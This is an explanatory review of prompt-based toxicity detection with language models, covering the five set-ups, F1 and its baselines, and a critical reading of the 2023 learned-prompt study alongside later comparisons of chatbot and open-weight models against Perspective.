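# Prompt-based toxicity detection with large language models: labelled data, transfer and robustness

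## What is a prompt-based toxicity detector, and how is it scored?

Toxicity detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a text is abusive or uncivil. Websites use it to screen comments, and AI developers use it to filter training text and to check what their models write. For years, they relied on trained classifiers, programs that learn from thousands of texts that people have marked as toxic or harmless. Large language models can also do the task. They learn from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and in doing so become able to answer questions about a passage in their input. A prompt-based toxicity detector is a language model whose input, the prompt, contains the text to be judged and an instruction, some examples or some rules. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

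### Toxicity and hate speech

The most common definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools for online discussion. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the conversation (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same wording.

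Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar working definition, which covers both attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language, and notes that international human rights law has no universal definition.

Suppose a reader comments under a news article, "Nobody with a working brain could have written this." The comment is toxic because it is rude and a few more like it might well make the journalist stop reading the replies. It is not hate speech, because it has nothing to do with anyone's race, religion or sexuality. A polite comment proposing that landlords turn away tenants of a certain faith is hate speech by the UN's definition, but whether it is toxic is less clear and depends on how much weight a reader gives to the word "unreasonable".

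Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, argue that detectors need to distinguish hate speech from offensive language because much offensive language online, including words that some communities use among themselves every day, is not hate speech. Datasets differ in where they draw this line. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no shared definition of toxic content.

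### One comment in five set-ups

A developer can use a language model to check the comment about the journalist for toxicity in five ways, which differ in what the developer changes and how many labelled texts the change requires.

**Zero-shot prompt.** The prompt holds an instruction and the comment, and no labelled examples. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put the text in quotation marks, asked below it whether the text contained rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and ended the prompt with the word "Answer" and a colon. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. They looked at two of them and computed

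score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. A threshold turns the score into a decision, so this comment counts as toxic if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The prompt needs no labelled data, but choosing a good threshold often does, and Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled texts to help choose theirs.

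Another method is to let the model write its answer and read the word. Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) did this in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, using the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. The method works even when a company gives no access to the probabilities. But a bare "yes" leaves no threshold to adjust, and the answer can change between runs if the model samples its words with some randomness. In their zero-shot test, Chiu and colleagues kept a little randomness and gave GPT-3 each comment 100 times.

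In a **few-shot prompt**, the developer adds a small number of labelled examples before the comment. The prompt might show "This is the dullest recipe on the site" with the answer "No", then "Only a fool would cook this" with the answer "Yes", and then the comment about the journalist with the answer left blank. The developer reads the answer as before. Chiu and colleagues used three examples. *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases* (Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2021) used 32, half positive and half negative, and chose the examples most similar to each new text. This method can therefore require more labelled data than the prompt shows, because the 32 examples are chosen from a larger labelled pool.

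**Prompt with a written policy.** The prompt contains rules like those a platform gives its human moderators, with definitions and exceptions. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried a very short early version by adding to their prompt's examples the question that defined offensiveness for the dataset's annotators. Labelled texts are needed to test a policy, but not to write one. The answer can again be a word or a probability, but the policy now determines what counts as toxic. A rule against personal insults catches the comment about the journalist, while a rule that protects harsh criticism of published work might let it through.

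In **prompt tuning**, a training procedure finds the prompt. Before a language model processes a text, it converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short sequence of extra vectors in front of the text and used labelled examples to adjust only those vectors until the model tended to produce the right label. The vectors need not correspond to real words. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, a learned prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. He et al. applied the method to toxicity with "Yes" and "No" as the labels, on training sets of 586 to 93,346 texts. After training, the developer supplies only the comment, because the learned vectors replace the question.

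**Fine-tuning** uses labelled data to change all of the model's weights, some of them, or a small set of added ones. A typical fine-tuned classifier takes the bare comment and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the developer compares with a threshold. The result is a trained classifier rather than a prompt-based detector, and the other four set-ups are usually compared with it. Fine-tuning every weight requires storing a full copy of the model for each task, which was one of Lester and colleagues' arguments for prompt tuning. A fine-tuned language model can also receive an instruction and reply "yes" or "no", so the form of the answer does not always show which kind of system produced it.

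### From counts to scores

All five set-ups end in a decision to flag a text or leave it alone, so the same arithmetic applies to each. Suppose a detector processes 200 comments, of which 100 are toxic:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Left alone | 20 | 90 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, here 80 of 90, or 0.889. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-toxic texts that it does not flag, 90 of 100, or 0.90. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are toxic. If toxic texts were rarer, precision would fall even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

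F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The detector above scores 160 / (160 + 10 + 20) = 0.842. The 90 harmless comments that it correctly left alone appear nowhere in the formula, and this has an awkward consequence. Take a detector that flags every text it receives, and let p be the share of texts that are toxic. Its sensitivity is 1, because it misses nothing, and its precision is p, because that is the toxic share of everything it flags. So

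F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

On balanced data, where p is 0.5, a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.667, even though its specificity is zero. Tossing a coin for each text would give about 0.5. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier's scores carry no information, flagging everything yields the highest expected F1, whatever the base rate. An F1 of 0.65 on a balanced dataset is therefore slightly worse than a detector would get by flagging every text.

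One partial remedy is macro-F1, the average of the F1 score with toxic texts as the positive class and the F1 score with non-toxic texts as the positive class. A detector that flags every text scores 0.667 and 0 on balanced data, so its macro-F1 is 0.333. In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) reported F1 for each class and the macro average. They left out accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, because a model that gives every text the same label can reach 70% when that label is common.

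Another measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A moderator still has to set a threshold, and F1 is an odd way to choose it. Lipton and colleagues show that when scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 attainable. That threshold can therefore never exceed 0.5, and a detector whose best F1 is 0.6 would flag texts with as little as a 30% chance of being toxic.

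### Datasets and baseline services

A few datasets recur in this literature. Mathew and colleagues built HateXplain from about 20,000 posts on Twitter and the social network Gab, which crowd workers marked as hateful, offensive or normal. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) presents Measuring Hate Speech, which places 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and fringe sites, labelled for offensiveness, intent, lewdness and whether they target a group. HateCheck is a suite of functional tests, made up of short constructed texts that each test one ability of a hate speech detector, such as handling negation. Jigsaw refers to several sets of online comments. One has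 about 160,000 English comments for training, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). Jigsaw used about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform for another public competition.

Researchers often reduce these labels to toxic or non-toxic. He et al. counted both hateful and offensive HateXplain posts as toxic, used zero as the cutoff on the Measuring Hate Speech scale, and discarded texts from the larger class until each dataset was balanced. The 0.667 baseline applies directly to results on balanced data like theirs.

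Two ready-made services, both trained classifiers, often serve as baselines. Jigsaw's Perspective API has given researchers and publishers free toxicity scores between 0 and 1 since 2017. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 83 of which treat it mainly as a baseline. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns separate scores for several categories of harmful content, including hate and harassment, so researchers must decide which categories to count as toxicity.

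Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. The announcement also says that Jigsaw would take no new usage requests after February 2026 and rules out direct help with migration. Perspective's scores were already hard to compare across studies. Jigsaw normalised them against an even split of toxic and non-toxic text, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers generally chose thresholds study by study. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When one team rescored an existing collection of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. Two papers that report a Perspective baseline may therefore have used different systems, and from January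 nobody will be able to rerun the comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for those texts.

### The first experiments, 2021 and 2022

In March 2021, Schick and colleagues tested this approach on two families of models, T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. For each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, they took the 10,000 GPT-2-generated sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion weights, agreed with Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5 reached 87.3%. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the test left out borderline cases and because the prompts used Perspective's own descriptions of the attributes, while Perspective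 also supplied the labels.

Wang and Chang got a much poorer result from a 774-million-weight GPT-2 on human-labelled social media posts. When asked a yes-or-no question, the model reached a macro-F1 between 0.50 and 0.55 on three datasets, where random guessing gives 0.50. The scores depended heavily on wording, and three versions of the question produced scores from 0.35 to 0.55 on SBIC. Wang and Chang then compared how probable each post was after an instruction to write something toxic with how probable it was after an instruction to avoid toxicity. With a few unlabelled posts added to show the style, this method raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. On one of the datasets, a simple list of bad words scored 0.65, higher than any of the prompts. Wang and Chang attribute this to the dataset's creators having used keywords to find the posts.

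GPT-3 was far larger but did not do much better with a zero-shot prompt. Chiu and colleagues measured 58% accuracy for racist comments and 55% for sexist ones on balanced data. The F1 for sexism was 0.63, below the 0.667 that flagging every comment would score. When the prompt included a short instruction and one sexist, one racist and one neutral example, accuracy rose to 83% for racism and 85% for sexism, although the whole experiment covered only 243 different comments.

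The benefit of using a larger model was clearer when prompts contained examples. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's 280-billion-weight model Gopher, reports an AUC of about 0.76 on Civil Comments with 20 examples in the prompt. This was much higher than smaller models scored, but much lower than classifiers trained for the task. The paper also reports bias in how Gopher classified comments about different groups of people.

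Prabhumoye and colleagues tested models with up to 530 billion parameters and prompts with up to 32 examples. On SBIC's offensiveness task, their F1 of 0.822 beat the 0.788 of an earlier fine-tuned model. But because 57.8% of the test posts are offensive, flagging every post would score 0.733, more than the 0.709 of their best keyword list. On lewd posts, which make up only 9.6% of the test set, the prompted model's F1 was 0.411, against 0.807 for the fine-tuned model. More encouragingly, cutting the pool of labelled examples from about 35,000 posts to 100 lowered the AUC by less than 2%.

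Unlike later chatbots and assistants, the GPT-2 and T5 models in these tests were not trained to follow instructions. Dan and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that models with this training generalise well as zero-shot and few-shot detectors, but that calibration remains a weakness, so a score of 0.9 from a newer model still does not mean a 90% chance that the comment is toxic.

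## What did the 2023 study of learned prompts find?

The 2021 and 2022 experiments used handwritten prompts, and a small change of wording could change the score a lot. In 2023, He and colleagues instead used prompt tuning, in which a training procedure finds the prompt. They measured the detectors' accuracy on five datasets, their performance with only 500 labelled texts, whether a prompt learned on one dataset worked on another, and whether altered spellings evaded detection. They say their approach is better than earlier work in all of these respects. The accuracy results are fairly solid, although the comparison with other detectors makes the learned prompts look better than they should. The transfer scores are poor, and the robustness test could not have revealed one likely kind of failure.

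He and colleagues tested the medium and large versions of GPT-2 and the small, base and large versions of T5, all of which predate instruction-following assistants. They used models with fewer than a billion weights because their hardware could not handle bigger ones.

### How prompt tuning works

For classification, He and colleagues used the method of Lester and colleagues, which puts learned vectors (100 by default) in front of the text's own vectors. The model processes them all as if they were one longer text.

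Training goes as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the prompt vectors. Lester and colleagues got their best results by copying in the vectors of the possible answers, which here are "Yes" and "No".
2. Place the prompt vectors in front of a labelled text and read the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
3. Compute the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. If a comment is toxic and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. At a probability of 0.60 it would be 0.51.
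4. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the prompt vectors. This calculation, called backpropagation, runs through the model's weights but leaves them as they are.
5. Move each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with more texts.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

φ* = argmin over φ of Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ)

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its correct answer, φ stands for the numbers in the prompt vectors and θ for the model's weights. The search runs over φ alone. Full fine-tuning can minimise the same sum by changing θ.

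He and colleagues ran 2,000 of these steps with 32 texts in each, which amounts to more than 100 passes through their smallest training set and less than one pass through their largest. Most of the improvement came early. On HateXplain, GPT-2 large had an F1 of 0.603 after 200 steps, 0.713 after 800 and 0.731 at the end.

A moderator cannot read the finished prompt as a set of written instructions. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each learned vector, they found clusters of related words, but the prompts made little sense as sequences. A platform that uses a learned prompt therefore has to test it to find out what it classifies as toxic. Researchers still use the method for other kinds of judgement. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) applies it to language models that grade dialogue, so that their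 grades match those of human annotators.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Four of the datasets were HateXplain, HateCheck, SBIC and Measuring Hate Speech. The fifth was USElectionHate20, for which Grimminger and Klinger (2021) labelled 3,000 tweets from the 2020 US election campaign in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*. He et al. learned a separate prompt for each model on each balanced dataset. The table gives F1 scores for T5-base, which had the best average, and for Perspective.

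| Dataset | Training texts | Perspective, threshold 0.5 | Perspective, best threshold | T5-base, handwritten prompt | T5-base, learned prompt | T5-base, prompt learned from 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 12,578 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.276 | 0.731 | 0.666 |
| USElectionHate20 | 586 | 0.506 | 0.762 | 0.289 | 0.833 | – |
| HateCheck | 1,998 | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.008 | 0.841 | 0.897 |
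| SBIC | 93,346 | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.782 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 22,700 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.188 | 0.775 | 0.694 |
| Average of five | | 0.690 | 0.768 | 0.169 | 0.805 | – |
| Average without USElectionHate20 | | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.140 | 0.798 | 0.760 |

The learned prompt averaged 0.805, compared with 0.690 for Perspective and 0.169 for a handwritten prompt on the same model. Two openly available classifiers trained on toxic comments averaged 0.633 and 0.620, below the 0.667 a detector would get by flagging every text.

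The handwritten prompt, Schick and colleagues' question about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, gave T5-base an F1 of only 0.169 because the model answered "No" to almost everything. It caught 11.4% of toxic texts, and its accuracy was 49.0%. T5-large tended to answer "Yes" to the same question. It caught 80.0% of toxic texts and reached an F1 of 0.630, but its accuracy was still only 54.0%. On HateXplain it flagged practically every post and scored 0.667, the same as flagging everything would. Both models' accuracy was close to chance, and the gap between their F1 scores mostly reflects which answer each model gave more often. Schick and colleagues had used labelled texts to set a threshold for this question, which might have helped here too. Prompt tuning did much more than correct a bias towards one word, since it raised T5-base's average accuracy from 49.0% to 79.4%.

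The learned prompt's advantage over Perspective depends heavily on the threshold. He and colleagues used 0.5 for their main comparison, but they also report Perspective's score at the best threshold for each dataset. Those thresholds, as low as 0.167 for SBIC, raise Perspective's average score to 0.768 and reduce the learned prompt's lead from 0.115 to 0.037. Choosing thresholds this way favours Perspective, but each learned prompt was trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled texts from the dataset on which it was tested, and Perspective had no such training. On Measuring Hate Speech, Perspective still beat the learned prompts of all five models.

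Fine-tuning the same model on the same texts would better isolate the benefit of prompt tuning. He and colleagues report one such comparison for toxicity classification, with T5-small on USElectionHate20. The learned prompt reached an accuracy of 71.2% within 6 minutes, while fine-tuning the whole model reached at most 61.9% in 100 minutes. That is a difference of 11 tweets in a test set of 118, for one small model on the smallest dataset, which is too little to generalise from. On a set of general language tasks, Lester and colleagues found that learned prompts caught up with fine-tuning only when the model had 11 billion weights. On Roman Urdu comments, Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, got an F1 of 0.87 from prompts that mixed fixed words with learned vectors, compared with about 0.93 in earlier work that fine-tuned a small set of added weights.

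Prompt tuning also failed outright in some cases. GPT-2 medium's prompt for HateXplain caught fewer than 1% of toxic posts and scored 0.016. T5-large averaged 0.772, below the smaller T5-base, although He and colleagues say that larger models usually did better. Lester and colleagues had seen erratic results across sizes when they used T5 as Google first released it. Google had trained that version to fill marked gaps in text, and some mid-sized models with a learned prompt never produced a valid answer on many tasks. Further training on ordinary text made the method reliable. It is hard to tell whether the same problem affected the toxicity prompts, because He and colleagues give only one score for each combination of model and dataset and don't report how much scores varied over repeated runs.

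Balancing the data also affects the scores. The balanced version of USElectionHate20 has 704 tweets, half of them toxic, which implies that about 352 of the original 3,000 tweets (12%) were toxic. T5-base's learned prompt flagged 84.7% of the toxic test tweets and 18.6% of the harmless ones. If those rates held when only 12% of tweets were toxic, precision would drop from 0.82 to about 0.38, and F1 from 0.833 to about 0.52. Grimminger and Klinger reported an F1 of 0.53 for their classifier, built on the language model BERT, and described the task as still challenging. The two F1 scores are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent progress on this dataset may come from removing most of the harmless tweets.

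He and colleagues examined all 20 of T5-base's errors on the election tweets and attributed half of them to wrong labels. For example, one tweet accusing the president of crimes was labelled non-toxic. This suggests the true accuracy could be higher than 83%. But they checked the labels only where T5-base's answers differed from them, and some answers counted as correct may also match wrong labels.

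### Learning a prompt from 500 texts

To find out how much labelled data the method needs, He and colleagues drew 500 training texts at random from each dataset except USElectionHate20, which has only 586. They also halved the number of training steps. T5-base averaged 0.760 on those four datasets, compared with 0.798 with the full training sets. Perspective averaged 0.737 on the same four at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.769 at its best thresholds.

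This is a good result for 500 labels. They make up about 0.5% of SBIC's training set, and the F1 there fell only from 0.844 to 0.782. But the 500-text prompt beat Perspective at its default threshold only on HateCheck and SBIC, and lost to it on HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. HateCheck is probably the easiest of the four to learn from a small sample, because its sentences follow a limited number of patterns. On the other three datasets, the 500-text prompt averages 0.714 and Perspective 0.721.

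Chance seems to have affected these results too. On HateCheck, reducing the number of texts from 1,998 to 500 raised T5-base's score from 0.841 to 0.897 but lowered T5-large's from 0.946 to 0.654. T5-large averaged just 0.679 over the four datasets, little better than flagging everything. A developer with 500 labels would therefore do well to keep some back to check the prompt.

He and colleagues suggest this procedure as an alternative to a ready-made service such as Perspective for new datasets. That advice is more pressing now that Jigsaw is about to close Perspective. Larger models may need even fewer labels. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023), from Google Research, reports state-of-the-art results from prompt tuning PaLM, a model with 62 billion weights, on as few as 80 labelled examples.

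### Using a prompt on another dataset

Lester and colleagues gave some reason to hope that learned prompts would transfer well. They argued that a model with frozen weights is less able to memorise the quirks of its training data. They trained prompts on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on six other question-answering datasets. The prompts beat full fine-tuning on four of these, with the largest gain, 12.5 points of F1, on questions from textbooks.

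He and colleagues took the five prompts that they had learned for T5-base and tried each one on the other four datasets. Each row of the table gives the F1 scores of all five prompts on one dataset. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the scores of prompts on their own datasets, for comparison:

| Tested on | HateXplain prompt | USElectionHate20 prompt | HateCheck prompt | SBIC prompt | Measuring Hate Speech prompt |
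|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.731 | 0.650 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.694 |
| USElectionHate20 | 0.488 | 0.833 | 0.297 | 0.404 | 0.581 |
| HateCheck | 0.373 | 0.472 | 0.841 | 0.646 | 0.610 |
| SBIC | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.534 | 0.844 | 0.518 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.579 | 0.655 | 0.775 |

The 20 transfer scores average 0.55. Only three exceed 0.667, the score of a detector that flags every text. Two are on Measuring Hate Speech and the other is on HateXplain. He and colleagues acknowledge that transfer was "less satisfying" in some cases, but they compare the better scores with Perspective's and do not mention the 0.667 baseline.

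F1 is a harsh measure here because it penalizes cautious detectors more than indiscriminate ones. The HateCheck prompt scored 0.297 on the election tweets because it caught only 18.6% of the toxic ones, though 73.3% of the tweets it flagged were toxic. The results look slightly better by accuracy, which averages 59.5% over the 20 pairs and is above 50% in every one, so the prompts transferred to some extent. The same prompts averaged 79.4% on their own datasets, so they lost about two thirds of their advantage over chance. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed toxicity, as it did for Perspective. An AUC would have shown how much, but the study reports only accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

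He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the breadth of the training data. Measuring Hate Speech covers insults, humiliation, violence and hate speech, and its prompt transferred best. They suspect that HateXplain and similar datasets define toxicity too narrowly. The results support the first point, because the Measuring Hate Speech prompt was more accurate than each other prompt on the three datasets that neither was trained on. The case against HateXplain is weaker. On the three datasets used to test both prompts, the HateXplain prompt had a much lower F1 than the Measuring Hate Speech prompt (0.427 against 0.570) but only slightly lower accuracy (58.7% against 61.9%), so much of its weakness came from answering "Yes" too rarely. Breadth also doesn't explain the result for SBIC. That dataset contains posts from several sites and has four times as many training texts as Measuring Hate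 Speech, but its prompt averaged only 56.1% accuracy on other datasets. Part of the difficulty must come from differences in labelling, since a personal insult with no protected target counts as harmless in HateCheck but can count as toxic in SBIC.

The study's proposed remedy is to add a small number of labelled texts from the new dataset. The evidence comes from the 500-text experiment, which learned a new prompt for each dataset. The study did not take a prompt learned on one dataset and continue training it on a few texts from another, so it can't show whether starting from an existing prompt would help. In practice, the remedy amounts to labelling several hundred texts and learning another prompt. The study also did not run a fine-tuned model through the same 20 tests, so it can't show whether freezing the weights helped transfer. Later studies compare prompt-based and fine-tuned detectors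 directly.

### Misspelled and spaced-out words

To test robustness, He and colleagues took 100 random toxic posts from HateCheck and ran T5-small on them with the prompt learned from that dataset. The model flagged 98. They then altered the toxic words by repeating a letter several times or putting spaces between letters, and with the same prompt the model flagged 97. They concluded that prompt tuning is robust to adversarial perturbation, meaning changes made to a text to fool a detector.

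All 100 posts were toxic, so the test measures only sensitivity. A detector that flags everything would have scored 100% both before and after the alterations. On the full HateCheck test set, T5-small caught 94.2% of the toxic posts, with an accuracy of 84.7%. On balanced data, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so its specificity was 2 × 0.847 − 0.942, or about 0.75. It therefore wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unaltered harmless posts. He and colleagues altered no harmless posts, so they could not have detected whether odd spelling itself made the model answer "Yes".

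Training on HateCheck could easily teach a detector that shortcut. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes five tests of unusual spelling, such as spaces between letters and digits in place of letters, and every post in those tests is hateful. The training data would therefore contain many disguised hateful posts, including some with one of the two disguises in the robustness test, but no harmless posts with the same disguises.

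Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, found that fine-tuning BERT on the suite produced the shortcut. One of their ordinary test tweets was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with a space after every letter. The classifier gave the correct label a probability of 98% before training on HateCheck and 1% afterwards. Their classifiers also became less accurate on ordinary tweets in general, even as they did very well on HateCheck. A learned prompt has far fewer trainable parameters than a fine-tuned classifier, and so less capacity to learn such a shortcut, but the 2023 test does not rule it out.

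Another problem is that the training and test data overlap. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases for HateCheck and produced 3,495 of them from 460 templates, by inserting different group names or slurs into the same sentence. The 2023 study by He and colleagues split HateCheck at random, so most test posts will have had a near-duplicate in the training set that differed only in the group it named. Röttger and colleagues meant HateCheck for evaluation, and they warn that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness. Detectors not trained on HateCheck did much worse on its posts with spaced-out letters. Perspective caught 74.0%, and two BERT classifiers fine-tuned on tweets caught 43.9% and 37.6%.

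The alterations were also random, whereas a person who wants to get a comment past a filter can try several versions and post whichever one works. Later studies of deliberate evasion search for such versions automatically. Even without an adversary, disguised words caused some errors in the 2023 study. He and colleagues attributed two of T5-base's 20 errors on the election tweets to variant spellings of offensive words and one to hateful hashtags.

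### Finding the toxic words

He and colleagues repeated the robustness test on a harder task, toxic span detection, in which the detector must mark the words that make a comment toxic. They used about 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform in which human raters had marked those words. They switched to prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*), which also keeps the model frozen but supplies learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. The model rewrites the comment without its toxic words, and a matching program compares the two versions to identify the words that were removed.

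T5-large with a learned prompt scored an F1 of 0.643 for marking toxic words, calculated from the characters that both the model and the raters had marked. SpanBERT, a model fine-tuned to label each word, scored 0.640, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training took 838 seconds for the prompt and 3,334 for SpanBERT, but at least part of the difference in time arose because the prompt made 5 passes through the data and SpanBERT made 100. Transfer looked better than it had for classification, as the prompt marked the right words in 85 of 100 posts from another dataset, which He and colleagues labelled themselves. They also trained prompts to rewrite toxic sentences politely. On one dataset, this lowered the average Perspective score from 0.775 to 0.213, while a model fine-tuned for the purpose lowered it to 0.180.

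When He and colleagues altered 100 comments in the same way as before, the span detector gave the same answer for only 57. In 38 it missed some or all of the toxic words, and in the other 5 it did better than on the original. Finding toxic words is harder than making a yes-or-no decision, so some drop is unsurprising, but they attribute it to the scarcity of altered words in the training comments. The disguised posts in HateCheck's training set are therefore a likely reason for the 97% on classification.

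## How accurate is a model given only a short instruction?

T5-base missed most toxic texts when its prompt contained only a handwritten question. Newer models, trained to follow instructions, do much better with such prompts. In published tests, their accuracy ranges from about 70% to above 95%. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the texts and labels. Even the best results imply many false alarms on a platform where toxic posts are rare.

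### Chatbot-era models against Perspective

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, used comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", and drew a balanced sample of 10,000 comments. In the prompt, they gave Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with an explanation. They then applied a cutoff to this rating to decide whether the comment was toxic.

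| System | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

All four language models had a higher F1 than Perspective, which scored below the 0.667 baseline for balanced data. As in the study of learned prompts, the comparison depends on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues used a different cutoff for each language model, such as 5 for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini Pro, but tried no threshold below 0.5 for Perspective. The lead is smaller on AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro scored between 0.77 and 0.81, and Perspective scored 0.76.

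GPT-4 was no more accurate than GPT-3.5 and only two points better than GPT-3, and the paper suggests that larger models may have reached a plateau on this task. The labels may be part of the reason, because labelling errors prevent any detector from scoring close to 100%. Two raters reviewed 100 comments that were labelled harmless but that GPT-4 had flagged as toxic, and they judged 28 of them to be toxic.

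On a subset of 1,000 comments, removing the definition from the prompt cut GPT-3.5's sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.13 and its accuracy from 0.73 to 0.54, barely better than chance. The model flagged far fewer comments without the definition, but its precision rose to 0.85, so a lower cutoff might have recovered some of the comments it missed. Telling the model to think step by step made almost no difference.

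Kumar and colleagues also tried the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It produced a readable rating for only 32% of the comments. It was 63% accurate on those comments, and the researchers judged it inadequate for moderation.

### Rude, intolerant and threatening posts on Bluesky

That judgement doesn't hold for newer open-weight models. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three that are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They compared these with four proprietary models, which users can reach only through a company's service: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

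Chou and colleagues collected English text posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter that publishes its moderators' decisions. They took posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with random posts that had no label. The prompt gave Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the category and asked for a yes or no. Their main results use only posts on which Bluesky and two human annotators agreed.

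| Models and posts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models, rudeness | 95–98% | 91–96% |
| All seven models, intolerance and threats | as low as 72% | 98–100% |
| Open-weight models, all categories | 81–97% | 91–100% |
| Proprietary models, all categories | 72–98% | 93–99% |

For rudeness, the models flagged harmless posts more often than they missed rude ones. The paper's abstract mistakenly states the reverse. For intolerance and threats, the models almost never flagged a harmless post, but all except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b missed many more of the real cases. A platform worried about threats would therefore learn little from a model's score on rudeness.

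The open-weight and proprietary ranges overlap almost completely, and no model was the most accurate in all three categories. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap with eight prompted models on 766 Reddit posts, although its prompt included some rules for borderline cases. The open-weight models Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.5 both scored an F1 of 0.73, between GPT-4o-mini at 0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini at 0.76. Another open-weight model, GLM-4-32B, scored only 0.50 because it caught 38% of the toxic posts.

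### Why 73% and 95% do not make a trend

Chou and colleagues report that their models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84% to 98% of posts, well above the 71% to 73% in the earlier study. Differences between the two tests, rather than better technology, probably explain a lot of the gap.

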